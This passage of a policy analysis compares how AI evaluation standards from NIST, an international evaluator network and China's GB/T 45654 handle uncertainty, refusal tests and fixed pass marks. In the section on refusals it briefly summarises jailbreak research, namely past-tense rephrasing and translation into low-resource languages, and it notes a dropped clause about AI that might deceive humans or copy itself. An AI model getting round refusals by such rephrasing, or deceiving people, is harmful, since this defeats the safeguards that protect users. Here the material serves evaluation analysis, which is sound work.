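Many of these points go back to older work on testing, so the overlap does not prove that NIST took them from the review. But the doubts are recognisably the same, and the last practice, "Report Qualified Claims", is about reporting them with the score. Suppose a model gets 70% on 200 multiple-choice chemistry questions. A company that follows the practice can report that figure with its uncertainty and describe the questions. To claim that the model "understands chemistry", the company would need evidence that the questions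 cover the subject. To claim that the model can replace a chemist, it would also need evidence about chemists' work, because the job involves much more than answering multiple-choice questions.

NIST also marks some practices as "emerging", a way of expressing doubt that the ISO/IEC drafting rules do not provide. These include measuring worst-case behaviour, and NIST asked commenters which other practices deserved the label. The label lets readers see that a practice is worth trying but that people have little experience with it.

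Even the glossary is worded more cautiously than its ISO/IEC counterpart. It defines robustness as maintaining performance "under a variety of circumstances", while the ISO/IEC vocabulary for AI uses "under any circumstances". NIST adapted the milder wording from another ISO/IEC document, a 2022 technical specification on trustworthiness, so a formal standards committee had already agreed on it.

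### Accuracy on these questions, or on questions like these

A confidence interval can still mislead if nobody specifies which quantity it estimates. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which NIST published in February 2026 as AI 800-3, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues distinguish two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the benchmark, and generalised accuracy is how well it would do on all the questions of the same kind that the benchmark could have contained.

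The best estimate is often the same for both, but the uncertainty is not. Language models can answer the same question differently on different attempts, which makes both quantities uncertain. Generalised accuracy is also uncertain because a different set of questions might have been easier or harder. In the simplest case:

> Standard error of benchmark accuracy = √(W / (n × K))
>
> Standard error of generalised accuracy = √((B + W / K) / n)

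Here n is the number of questions, and K is the number of times the tester asks each one. W is the average variance between a model's attempts at the same question, and B is the variance between questions in how often the model answers correctly.

Take an invented benchmark of 200 questions. The model always gets 120 right, always gets 40 wrong and gets the other 40 right half the time, so its accuracy is 70%. For this model, W is 0.05 and B is 0.16. The 95% confidence intervals are about 1.96 standard errors on either side:

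| Test | Benchmark accuracy | Generalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 200 questions, each asked once | 70% ± 3.1 points | 70% ± 6.4 points |
| 200 questions, each asked ten times | 70% ± 1.0 points | 70% ± 5.6 points |
| 800 questions of the same mix, each asked once | 70% ± 1.5 points | 70% ± 3.2 points |

Asking the same 200 questions ten times makes the estimate of benchmark accuracy very precise but hardly improves the estimate of generalised accuracy. No number of repeats will narrow the interval for generalised accuracy below about 5.5 points either way, so the tester would need more questions to narrow it further.

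The difference can determine which of two models looks better. Suppose each model gives the same answer every time it is asked a given question from the 200. Model A is right on 24 questions that model B gets wrong, and B is right on 16 that A gets wrong. A's four-point lead is then certain for this benchmark. For questions of this kind in general, the interval runs from about −2 to 10 points, so B could be as good or better. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, notes that models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

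Keller and colleagues tested a more elaborate method, generalised linear mixed models, on 22 language models and three popular benchmarks. The method estimates each question's difficulty and each language model's capability, and usually gives narrower intervals. It also needs more assumptions, which the report tells evaluators to disclose.

None of these intervals accounts for a badly chosen set of questions. The formula for generalised accuracy treats the questions as a random sample, but only 17.1% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used random sampling even in part. If all the questions come from the no-calculator exam, the interval applies only to other questions with easy arithmetic. Statistics also can't establish construct validity. *EvalSafetyGap* says that a benchmark can "reproduce the same score" while systematically missing part of what it is supposed to measure.

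### Objections from Princeton and from civil rights groups

Researchers at Princeton welcomed the draft of AI 800-2 but thought it paid too little attention to reliability. Their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports on more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers gave agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) the same tasks five times, and the outcome often changed between runs.

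An average score doesn't show whether an agent fails the same tasks each time. Suppose two agents each complete 80% of 100 tasks. One always fails the same 20 tasks, while the other has a one-in-five chance of failing any task on any attempt. The first agent would complete 80 of the tasks in all five of five runs, but the second would do that for only about 33 (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A company could avoid giving the first agent the tasks it can't do, but it would have to check all of the second agent's work.

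The draft discusses repeated trials, but researchers at Princeton University object that it treats them mainly as a way to estimate the average with more certainty. They want NIST to make consistency a separate objective, along with robustness to rephrased instructions, an agent's ability to predict its own failures, and the severity of those failures. They found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy in models released between early 2024 and late 2025. They call these findings preliminary, and newer models may behave differently, but the arithmetic applies to any model whose answers vary.

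NIST already had part of the answer in AI 800-3, which separates variation between questions from variation between attempts at the same question. A group of models averaged about 83% on each of two tasks in one benchmark, but their answers to individual questions were more consistent when reading tables than when identifying logical fallacies. AI 800-2 could recommend reporting both kinds of variation, and evaluators who ask each question several times would need no new data to do so.

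The civil rights groups' objection is about what evaluators choose to measure. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other organisations signed NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). NFHA had tried out the draft by testing whether language models steer homebuyers towards different areas because of their race. It concluded that evaluators make their most important decisions at the start, when they define their objective, and that the draft gives them no explicit guidance on civil rights.

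In its letter, NFHA asks NIST to recommend tests for discrimination wherever AI systems affect housing, lending, employment and similar matters, with results broken down by protected group. It also asks for human review alongside automated scoring, because its own staff found made-up answers and faulty prompts that the automated scoring had missed. Some of the requests, such as the one to "require" monitoring after a system is in use, go beyond what voluntary guidance can do. But the central point is a good one, because a company could report, with a sound confidence interval, that its model answers 95% of questions about mortgages correctly without ever checking whether it gives black and white customers the same advice.

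Politics may make NIST reluctant to act on the letter. A March presentation by NIST (2026) lists the agency's tasks under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, including removing references to diversity and equity from its risk management framework. Testing for illegal discrimination is a separate issue, because companies must obey civil rights law whatever the framework contains.

### What later documents kept

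Neither objection seems to have led to a new version by the summer. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes from nine countries and the EU, published *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators. It builds on AI 800-2 and still links to the January draft. A post by the UK's AI Security Institute, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), calls it the network's first such guide.

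The guide also shows research wording entering official guidance almost unchanged. Two of the review's eight checklists reappear in it nearly word for word:

| Bean and colleagues | The network's guide |
|---|---|
| "Provide a precise and operational definition for the phenomenon being measured" | "Provide a precise and operational definition for what is being measured" |
| Measure sub-components separately | Measure them separately, or in a way that does not confuse them with the main skill |
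| "Discuss the limitations and design trade-offs of the benchmark concerning construct validity" | The same words |

The researchers may have helped bring the review's text into the guide, because the UK AI Security Institute belongs to the network and is also listed as an affiliation on the review. The one softened item is reasonable, as Bean and colleagues accept that a combined measure can sometimes be useful. A bigger change is that the review calls for a benchmark's authors to discuss its limitations, while the guide calls for this from evaluators who may only have downloaded the benchmark.

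The guide does not cover how to interpret results, so it has no equivalent of NIST's practice on qualified claims, though it does tell evaluators to report uncertainty. It still recommends repeated trials to "reduce uncertainty and quantify sampling variation", an approach the Princeton researchers criticised. It refers readers to their research only for tests of agents, which are outside its scope. Its hiring tool example is about whether a business would rather miss good candidates or interview weak ones, and does not mention discrimination.

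According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST began a testing programme in July 2026 that keeps its test data from developers. This directly addresses contamination. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reports that in August NIST released a draft framework for organisations that want to build evaluations around their own objectives. A housing authority could use such a framework to test for racial steering, but only if it thought to include that test.

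A revised AI 800-2 may appear under another number. In November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor to AI 100-2, its catalogue of attacks, as SP 2400-102, with "SI", for super intelligence, in place of "AI". Two weeks later, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced another draft in the series, SP 2400-801, with comments open until 22 February 2027. Readers checking whether NIST answered the objections could miss a revision unless they search by subject as well as by number.

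### Zero Drafts: writing the text before the committee does

NIST also tries to influence formal standards through its Zero Drafts pilot, which began in March 2025, according to BABL AI's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Outline for AI Testing*. NIST staff write a full draft of a standard, collect public comments and then offer the text to a standards body, whose committee can use it as a starting point.

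This lets researchers defend a caveat early on, because they can write to NIST directly about a misreported finding without joining a national delegation or waiting for the enquiry. Once a committee adopts the text, the usual procedure applies and its members can remove anything NIST kept. But they have to propose the deletion, which other members will notice, whereas a caveat left out of the first draft may go unnoticed.

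NIST chose the testing of AI systems and the documentation of models and datasets as the pilot's two subjects. It published a detailed outline on testing in 2025 and took comments for the first full draft until 12 September. In the outline, NIST puts specific test methods, some of them immature, in an appendix and asks readers to point out anything that is not ready for standardisation. Committees seldom ask for this so openly. Researchers can use the request to try to get a weak method removed, which may be better than keeping it with a caveat that later readers ignore.

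The documentation draft followed in July 2026. Two well-known research papers had done early work on the same subject. *Datasheets for Datasets*, by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, suggested that every dataset come with answers to a list of questions, such as why it was created, how the data was collected and what it should not be used for. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, proposed a similar document for models. A model card describes the intended uses, gives results for different groups of people and has a section for caveats.

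Both formats suit a standard unusually well because they include a separate section for doubts. An auditor can check whether a company has filled in that section without deciding whether the caveats are right. But a company could also fill it with a general remark such as "results may vary." A standard could prevent this by requiring a list of untested conditions instead.

### What a formal testing standard would do to the doubts

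NIST wants its testing draft to fit in with ISO/IEC standards on the subject. These include two technical specifications in the 42119 series, Part 7 on red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave) and Part 8 on testing generative AI. In either of them, NIST's hedges would have to fit the ISO/IEC drafting rules:

| In AI 800-2 | Nearest ISO/IEC form | Effect on the doubt |
|---|---|---|
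| A practice marked "emerging" | A recommendation, or text in an informative annex | Readers can no longer tell that the practice is new, unless a note explains it |
| "Consider reporting" results for each question | "Should report" | The advice becomes firmer |
| Prompt format "may introduce" variation | "Can introduce" | None |
| Report qualified claims | "Shall state" the number of questions, the interval and what the test measures | An auditor can check the facts, but not easily whether the claim goes too far |

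Red teaming is harder to standardise than a benchmark because the result depends so much on who does it. If ten testers spend a week trying to make a chatbot reveal customers' data and fail, the company has learned that those ten people could not do it in a week. A specification could reasonably require the exercise and a report stating who took part, what they tried and how long they had. If it let the company call the chatbot secure afterwards, it would repeat the mistake researchers found in early tests of defences against adversarial examples.

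Tests of generative AI have a different weakness, since their questions often have no single correct answer. Many testers therefore have another language model grade the answers, and the network's guide recommends checking this judge against human graders. To see why, suppose 10 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers are harmful. A judge that catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones will flag about 59 answers, about 50 of them harmless. If a standard allowed at most 2% of answers to be flagged, the chatbot would fail because of the judge's mistakes. A committee could avoid this by requiring companies to report the judge's error rates with the score.

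### Do the doubts survive because the guidance is voluntary?

There are good reasons to believe this explanation. No company can fail AI 800-2, so NIST did not have to turn each doubt into something an auditor could verify. NIST also did not need votes from national bodies, and companies have little reason to fight over a sentence they can ignore without penalty.

But other voluntary texts have kept fewer of the researchers' doubts. The British code of practice on AI security was voluntary when it said that systems must be designed to "withstand" attacks, and the international network's voluntary guide leaves out interpretation. Some texts with more legal weight have kept more of the doubts. The European draft on bias acknowledges that measures of fairness conflict, and the network notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply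 with the AI Act, requires evaluations to demonstrate internal and external validity.

The subject of the guidance probably matters as much as its legal status. Doubts about measurement are unusually easy to turn into instructions. "This score is uncertain" becomes "report a confidence interval", and "this test may measure something else" becomes "document what it measures". A doubt about whether any defence will hold against future attackers can't be turned into an instruction this way. It also helped that NIST staff work on measurement themselves. AI 800-3 is their original research on the uncertainty that AI 800-2 tells evaluators to report, so they didn't need to take the caveat from someone else's paper.

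A better test of the explanation will come if the guidance starts to have consequences. Under an agreement NIST describes, CAISI helps the General Services Administration, which buys for the US government, evaluate AI systems during procurement. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), from a small group that works on standards for AI agents, points out that certifiers and insurers also want to use evaluation results. It argues that certification needs defined pass marks, which the draft does not address. China has already set such marks for chatbots.

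Suppose a government buyer requires at least 70% accuracy, and a model gets 72% on 200 questions, each asked once. The model passes if the contract covers only those 200 questions, but if it covers all questions of that kind, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 66% to 78%, and the buyer can't be confident that the model meets the requirement. The contract could account for this uncertainty by requiring the lower end of the interval to be above 70%. A model scoring 72% would then have to be tested on about 1,940 questions to pass, and someone would have to pay for the extra 1,740.

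## China's generative AI standard: refusal and content tests with fixed pass marks

China's national standard for generative AI sets fixed pass marks, which NIST and the European committees have avoided. In a safety test, at least 90% of a model's answers must be acceptable, whichever company built the model and whatever it is for. An annex adds that a model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. An assessor can easily apply these numbers, but the standard gives no source for them.

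### From technical document to national standard

Technical Committee 260 (TC260), which writes China's cybersecurity standards, published a first draft of its generative AI requirements on 11 October 2023 and took comments for two weeks, according to Digital Policy Alert. It released the final version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), on 29 February 2024 as technical document TC260-003. The document ranked below a national standard, but TC260 expected companies to assess themselves against it and submit the report when they filed a service with the authorities. SESEC, a European project that follows standardisation in China, says it sets a clear standard for the security assessment in Article 17 of the Interim Measures, the 2023 rules on public generative AI services.

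TC260 then turned the document into a national standard. In April 2024 it invited companies to join pilot trials, as SESEC reports, and in May it asked for comments on a draft. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and the Standardization Administration of China (SAC) issued the final version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654-2025), on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November. Going from first draft to national standard took 18 months, about half the time European committees need for drafting alone. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, completed an English translation on 28 May 2026. The translation's notes mention earlier drafts but no later amendment.

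GB/T 45654 is a recommended standard and creates no duty by itself, but its introduction links it to the filing process for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. *How China Sees AI Safety*, a 2025 China Media Project article, explains that companies can legally launch a model only after filing it with the internet regulator and meeting the regulator's standards. For a company with a public chatbot, the recommended pass mark therefore probably works much like a licence condition.

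Under TC260-003, companies that only partly met the requirements could report this, describe what they had done and set out a plan for the rest, although TC260 did not specify whether the authorities would accept this. GB/T 45654 no longer describes that option.

The standard lists 41 organisations and more than 80 people as drafters. More than half of the organisations are companies, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek. The others are universities, research institutes and state bodies, including an institute of the Ministry of Public Security. This is more than outsiders can find out about JTC 21, but the list does not show who proposed the pass marks.

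### Thirty-one risks and five tests

The standard divides unacceptable content into 31 risks in five groups:

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, harm to the national image, terrorism, pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender or age | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Breach of copyright, disclosure of trade secrets | 20 |
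| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, invasion of privacy | 20 |
| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Wrong or useless medical information | 20 |

Companies build their own banks of test questions, and testers draw random samples from them. Two further tests concern training data:

| What is tested | Size of bank | Sample | Pass mark | Status in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
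| Answers | 2,000 questions | 1,000 checked by people, 1,000 by software | At least 90% acceptable in each | Mark binding, the rest in an annex |
| Questions to refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused | Annex |
| Questions not to refuse | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused | Annex |
| Each source of training data | – | Random, no size in the requirement | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content | Binding |
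| Training data after filtering | – | 4,000 items of each type checked by people, 10% of the data by software | At least 96% and 98% acceptable | Annex |

The Chinese original, SAMR and SAC's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), uses the word for "shall" (应) in the 90% clause and labels both annexes as informative, meaning they are not mandatory. China Media Project therefore slightly overstates the standard when it writes that it requires a bank of 2,000 questions with monthly updates. Both details are in the annex on test methods, although the regulator may in practice expect companies to follow it.

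The 90% mark is binding, but informative text defines which answers count as acceptable. According to a note, an answer is acceptable if it contains none of the 31 risks, which are listed in the other annex. For the refusal tests, the error tolerance is informative. The main text requires a model to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to produce illegal content, and to answer all others. Read literally, this allows no errors, but the annex lets a model answer up to 5% of the questions it should refuse and refuse up to 5% of those it should answer.

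The 90% mark applies to a model's raw output, before any other processing. Companies must also screen what users type, so users may see fewer unacceptable answers than the test suggests.

### What changed between the versions

The numbers stayed the same throughout, but their force did not. CSET's translation of the October 2023 draft already has all three marks for answers and refusals. The May 2024 text, SAMR and SAC's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), moved them to an annex, and the final version brought only one of them back:

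| Provision | Draft, October 2023 | TC260-003, February 2024 | Draft, May 2024 | GB/T 45654, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of answers acceptable | Shall | Shall | Annex | Shall |
| 95% and 5% marks for refusals | Shall | Shall | Annex | Annex |
| Bank of 2,000 questions | Shall | Should | Annex | Annex |
| List of 31 risks | Normative | Normative | Informative | Informative |

The committee also made one requirement much more realistic by adding a qualification that researchers would insist on. Under the first draft, a model's answers "shall not contain erroneous content", which no language model could achieve. TC260-003 instead requires companies to take technical measures to reduce errors, and the final standard keeps that wording.

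TC260-003 told companies to take measures such as suspending users who entered illegal or unhealthy content three times in a row or five times in a day. In another change, GB/T 45654 lets each company set the limit, so the committee was willing to drop fixed figures it considered unnecessary.

### Where the numbers come from

The five items in the final standard's bibliography are three other national standards, a guide to labelling AI-generated content and the Interim Measures. None is a research paper. The standard does not explain why 90% is enough, or why it allows twice as many errors in ordinary answers as in refusals.

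The committee had access to relevant expertise through Fudan University, a drafting organisation that helped develop Flames, a Chinese benchmark of how well a model's answers fit human values. But ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, an issue of a newsletter on Chinese AI, dates the release of Flames to November 2023, a month after the draft with the pass marks. The published benchmark therefore can't have been the source of the marks, though unpublished work might have been. The pilot trials of 2024 might have shown which marks companies could meet, but the standard does not mention any results.

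The pass marks look like a convention or a compromise, which is how many useful limits start. But a company that scores 89% cannot look up what harm one more point is supposed to prevent, and a committee revising the mark has no published evidence to start from. The standard has meanwhile influenced research, since other researchers have built a Chinese safety benchmark on its risk categories.

### Nine hundred acceptable answers out of a thousand

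Suppose a tester draws 1,000 questions and finds 900 answers acceptable. The model passes with nothing to spare. The 95% confidence interval is:

> 0.90 ± 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / 1,000) ≈ 0.90 ± 0.019

The true rate is therefore probably between 88% and 92%, though this range applies only to questions like those in the sample. The refusal tests are less precise because they use only 300 questions each. If a model refuses 285 of 300 questions that it should refuse, the interval for its true refusal rate is about 92% to 97%. If it refuses 15 of 300 harmless questions, the interval for its wrongful refusal rate is about 3% to 8%.

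A model that gives acceptable answers 89% of the time has roughly a one-in-six chance of giving at least 900 acceptable answers to 1,000 questions. If its developer can test it three times with new questions and report the best result, the chance rises above 40%. GB/T 45654 sets no limit on repeated tests. To be reasonably sure that a model's true rate is above 90%, the tester would have to require about 920 acceptable answers.

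The rule for training data has the same weakness. Before collecting data from a website, a company must check a random sample of the site's content, but the rule sets no minimum sample size. If 8% of the content is unacceptable and the company checks 100 items, it has about an 18% chance of finding five or fewer unacceptable items and accepting the site.

The composition of the question bank can matter even more than sampling error. The annex's minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so a company building a bank of 2,000 can choose the other 870. Questions about socialist core values can therefore make up anything from 20% to 63.5% of the bank. A model that gives acceptable answers to 80% of those questions and 98% of all others would have an expected score of 94.4% with the smallest share and 86.6% with the largest. It would normally pass the first test and fail the second, even though both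 banks follow the annex.

A model can also get a high overall mark while failing completely on a single risk. The annex sets a minimum of 20 questions on harm to people's physical or mental health, which is 1% of the smallest permitted bank. A model could get all of them wrong and lose only one percentage point. The committee could prevent this by adding a minimum mark for each risk, but the banks would have to be larger, because even 18 acceptable answers out of 20 would be compatible with a true rate of acceptable answers of about 70%.

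### Refusals, wording and language

A chatbot that refused every question would be useless, but it would score 100% on the questions it should refuse. It would probably also do well on the test of whether answers are acceptable, since a refusal contains little that anyone could object to. The test with harmless questions would catch it. That test's subjects are well chosen because they include ones that a cautious company might train its model to avoid, such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and religious or other beliefs.

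In 2023, Röttger and colleagues published *XSTest*, which includes 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process (a running computer program). It also includes 200 unsafe prompts, to test whether models can tell the difference. The Chinese annex also tests models on both harmless and unsafe questions, but it does not require the harmless ones to look dangerous. A company could fill much of its question bank with questions about rivers and festivals that hardly any model would refuse.

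XSTest also distinguishes full refusals from partial ones, whereas the Chinese standard does not define a refusal, so the tester has to decide whether an evasive answer counts as one. China Media Project asked three Chinese chatbots in English to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's chatbots recommended none and gave a stock statement about the government's work to preserve ethnic cultures. Alibaba's named some programmes but included similar statements. If a model flatly refuses 10 of 300 harmless questions and answers another 20 with a stock statement, its wrongful refusal rate is 3.3%, which passes, or 10%, which fails, depending on whether the tester counts the statements as refusals.

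Small changes in wording can also change the result. In 2024 Andriushchenko and Flammarion rewrote harmful requests in the past tense, asking how people used to do something. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, complied with 1% of the direct requests but with 88% when the researchers tried up to 20 rewritten versions of each. Newer models may resist this trick, but a 95% refusal rate on one set of phrasings is still weak evidence that a model will refuse a determined user. The Chinese annex does not ask testers to rephrase or repeat questions.

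In 2023 Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful English requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu. GPT-4 complied with fewer than 1% of the English requests, but attackers who could choose among several of these languages succeeded 79% of the time. The 2025 annex requires question banks to cover every language a service supports, which neither TC260-003 nor the May 2024 draft did. However, it sets no minimum for each language, so a service that supports Chinese and English could meet the requirement with 1,990 Chinese questions and ten English ones.

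Questions also become less informative once developers know them. The annex recommends updating the question banks at least monthly, far more often than some researchers update their benchmarks. When ChinAI checked three Chinese safety benchmarks in 2025, two had not been updated for well over a year. The third reported new results every quarter but did not attribute scores to particular companies, and its latest round covered only hallucination (made-up information).

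But the annex does not specify how many questions must change each month. The main text also suggests that companies use a bank of risky questions to improve a model and then test it again, without requiring them to keep those questions out of the official test. A model improved with these questions may pass because it has memorised them. A higher pass mark would not solve this problem of construct validity.

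### The case for fixed marks

Fixed pass marks have advantages over the European approach, in which providers set and justify their own thresholds. A company cannot lower the pass mark after seeing its results, and an assessor doesn't have to decide whether a written justification is persuasive. A small company also knows, before it spends money on development, what it has to achieve.

Fixed pass marks are also quick to apply, which matters when there are so many services. ChinAI cites an analysis of 3,739 generative AI tools in China's algorithm registry. If an assessor needed two days to study the reasons behind each tool's thresholds, the work would take almost 7,500 working days. Once the test is done, comparing the result with a 90% pass mark takes a minute.

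Companies write their own test questions, so the same pass mark can be easier for one company to meet than for another. The regulator could correct this by keeping a shared bank of questions hidden from developers, as NIST does with the data in its 2026 testing programme. It could then test every company on the same questions and replace any that leaked. The pass marks would still be arbitrary, but a score of 90% would mean the same thing for each company.

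As with robustness, a single pass mark does not reflect how much the harm from an error varies between uses. GB/T 45654 sets no higher mark for medical information, counselling and similar services. It requires protective measures "appropriate to the level of risk" for them, which calls for the kind of judgement that a fixed number was supposed to avoid.

CSET's translators doubt how far the authorities can enforce the stricter measures in SAMR and SAC's final text, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. The standard requires a company to reassess its model after an important update, but does not define "important". A company that makes small changes every week could argue that none of them requires a new assessment.

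### Political content and safety

The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means both safety and security, and the standard uses it for political control as well as for the protection of users. Its requirements fall roughly into three kinds:

| Kind | Examples in GB/T 45654 | Does it have a pass mark? |
|---|---|---|
| Political content | Subversion, separatism, harm to the national image | Yes |
| Harm to users and other people | Discrimination, invasion of privacy, harm to health | Yes, within the same overall score |
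| Security of the model | Checks for backdoors, monitoring for malicious inputs, separation of training from use | No, companies only have to take measures |

Some risks are hard to classify. Researchers everywhere would want a chatbot to refuse to promote terrorism, but what it refuses depends on how terrorism is defined. A body that played a key part in drafting the standard also helped write sample questions that are sold as a supplement to it. According to China Media Project, in these questions advocacy of human rights counts as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public art as possible forms of terrorism and extremism. The samples are not part of the standard, but they suggest how testers may interpret it.

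The political risks also get more weight in the tests. Each of the eight risks under socialist core values needs at least 50 questions, compared with 20 for harm to health. The bank of questions the model should refuse has to cover only the core values and discrimination groups, so a company could leave out requests for help with self-harm. A high score therefore partly measures obedience to Chinese political rules, and buyers in other countries should not read it as a general safety rating.

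The political rules also cover training data, for which TC260 has a separate standard, GB/T 45652. CSET translated a draft of it, SAMR and SAC's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*. China issued the final version in April 2025, but CSET had found no public copy at the time of its translation, so outsiders may be unable to check whether the wording changed.

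The final standard omits some of the dangers that concern safety researchers most. TC260-003 required companies to pay attention to long-term risks, including AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to the possible use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. SAMR and SAC's May 2024 draft dropped this passage, and the final standard does not restore it. The drafters may have removed it because an auditor can hardly verify that a company has paid attention to something. But they could have made part of it testable by adding questions about weapons and malware to those a model must refuse.

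The list of 31 risks in GB/T 45654 does not include weapons or malware by name, although a company could test for them under terrorism or "other content prohibited by laws". A chatbot could therefore pass every test in the standard without being asked how to make a pathogen. TC260 covers such dangers in a separate, voluntary risk management framework.

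## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The Chinese standard sets pass marks that have no published source, while the European draft on bias appears to keep the main point of a ten-year-old proof. The other texts fall between these two in how much of the research they keep, and what they lose varies. A committee can repair some of the losses by changing one word, but others reflect a decision about whose interests matter, which research can't settle.

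### Five kinds of loss

| Loss or change | Clearest example | Related example |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions dropped from a definition | Robustness "under any circumstances" (ISO/IEC) | The duty to "withstand" attacks (EN 304 223) |
| Negative results left out | A weak attack listed without a warning (ISO/IEC 24029-3, draft) | No heading for the conflict between fairness measures (TR 24027, TS 12791) |
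| A measurement replaced by a duty to document | Robustness thresholds that companies set and justify (ISO/IEC 24029-3, draft) | Criteria for acceptable risk (prEN 18228) |
| A number without a source | At least 90% of answers acceptable (GB/T 45654) | The four-fifths ratio in fairness software |
| A change in whose harm counts | Bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer" (prEN 18283) | Harm to the national image scored together with harm to users (GB/T 45654) |

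Dropped conditions are the easiest to restore, because a careful reader of the definition can see the problem without reading the research. A missing negative result is much harder to spot. An engineer who finds the Fast Gradient Sign Method in a list of attacks has no reason to suspect that researchers advise against using it alone, so someone on the committee has to know the literature.

When a standard requires documentation, only some of the detail in the research is lost. An auditor gets most of what a researcher would have reported if the company must record the type and size of the perturbation along with the result. But if the company only has to justify its threshold, the auditor receives its reasoning and no measurement.

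An unsourced number may not be based on any finding. TC260's 90% mark may therefore have no caveats to restore, but TC260 could still explain how it chose the mark.

A standard can change whose harm counts without making a scientific error, so a reader could check every reference and still miss the change. Yet this is the only kind of loss that an outside body caught in time. The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for Article 17 because that standard deals with risk to the organisation. Its officials were responsible for comparing the standard with the law, a check that nobody is assigned to make against research papers.

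The wrong reference for the CLEVER score fits none of the five categories, because the drafters sent readers to a different test rather than removing anything.

### What survived

Committees kept doubts most reliably when they could turn them into requirements for companies. Robustness depends on the inputs, so the ISO/IEC draft requires an organisation to define its domain. Developers may discover poisoned data late or never, so ETSI requires them to document their public sources. Fairness measures conflict, so the European draft, as Napolitano describes it, requires providers to choose one for each risk and explain why. TC260 even added a qualification between versions, replacing a ban on erroneous answers with a duty to take measures against them.

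Doubts that don't require a company to do anything usually ended up in non-binding text. JTC 21 put the sentence denying any guarantee against attacks in the introduction to its cybersecurity draft. ISO/IEC give a good warning in the robustness draft about techniques that show which parts of an input influenced a model's output. Each analysis is valid for only one input, and generalising from several amplifies the bias of the person interpreting them. But the warning is not a requirement, so a company can generalise anyway and still claim conformity.

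### How long the findings took

In the table below, each interval starts from a paper that states the finding clearly. The intervals are rough because research on most of these subjects began earlier and because older standards documents may exist outside these cases.

| Finding or rule | Paper | First standards document | First requirement on the subject | Paper to document | Document to requirement |
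|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A weak attack makes a model look robust | 2018 | TR 24029-1, March 2021 | ISO/IEC 24029-3, December 2025 (draft) | 3 years | Almost 5 years |
| Defences against attacks often fail | 2018 | TR 24029-1, March 2021 | ETSI TS 104 223, April 2025 | 3 years | 4 years |
| Measures of fairness conflict | 2016 | TR 24027, November 2021 | prEN 18283, October 2026 (draft) | 5 years | 5 years |
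| Many benchmarks lack evidence of construct validity | November 2025 | NIST AI 800-2, January 2026 (draft) | None | 2 months | – |
| Pass marks for chatbots | None cited | TC260 draft, October 2023 | TC260-003, February 2024 | – | Under 5 months |

Requirements on a subject may not reflect the research finding about it. The robustness draft sets requirements for thresholds and metrics, but none in its clause on attacks. Part 2 of the series, a standard that ISO/IEC published in 2023, could already contain requirements, but it covers mathematical proofs, which do not depend on the choice of attack.

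Each interval includes the time researchers needed to agree, the time before anyone started a project, and the time the committee then took. These are easy to separate for the fairness result, because it is a mathematical proof and left researchers little to settle after 2016. JTC 21 began its bias project in November 2024 and sent the draft to enquiry 23 months later. About eight of the ten years therefore passed before the project began, so JTC 21, which finally dealt with the conflict, was not the main cause of the delay. During those eight years SC 42 published two documents on bias, neither of which had a heading for the conflict.

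The CLEVER score has a similar history. The score, a critique of it and the inventors' reply all appeared in 2018. SC 42 started Part 3 five years later and had an enquiry draft after two years and three months. That is not slow for ISO, since *Regulatory landscape of nanotechnology and nanoplastics from a global perspective* puts the usual time for a complete ISO standard at two to four years.

Research on attacks took longer to settle. Researchers showed in 2018 that many defences failed, in 2020 that newer ones failed too, and in 2025 that the same attack can give very different results in different software. A committee that had fixed a detailed test method in 2018 would have had to revise it several times. Some waiting was sensible here, but it does not excuse omitting the warning about one-step attacks, because researchers had published that warning by 2019.

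NIST's two months are not really comparable with the times in the other cases, because psychologists had worked on construct validity long before anyone applied it to language models, and NIST did not need a vote.

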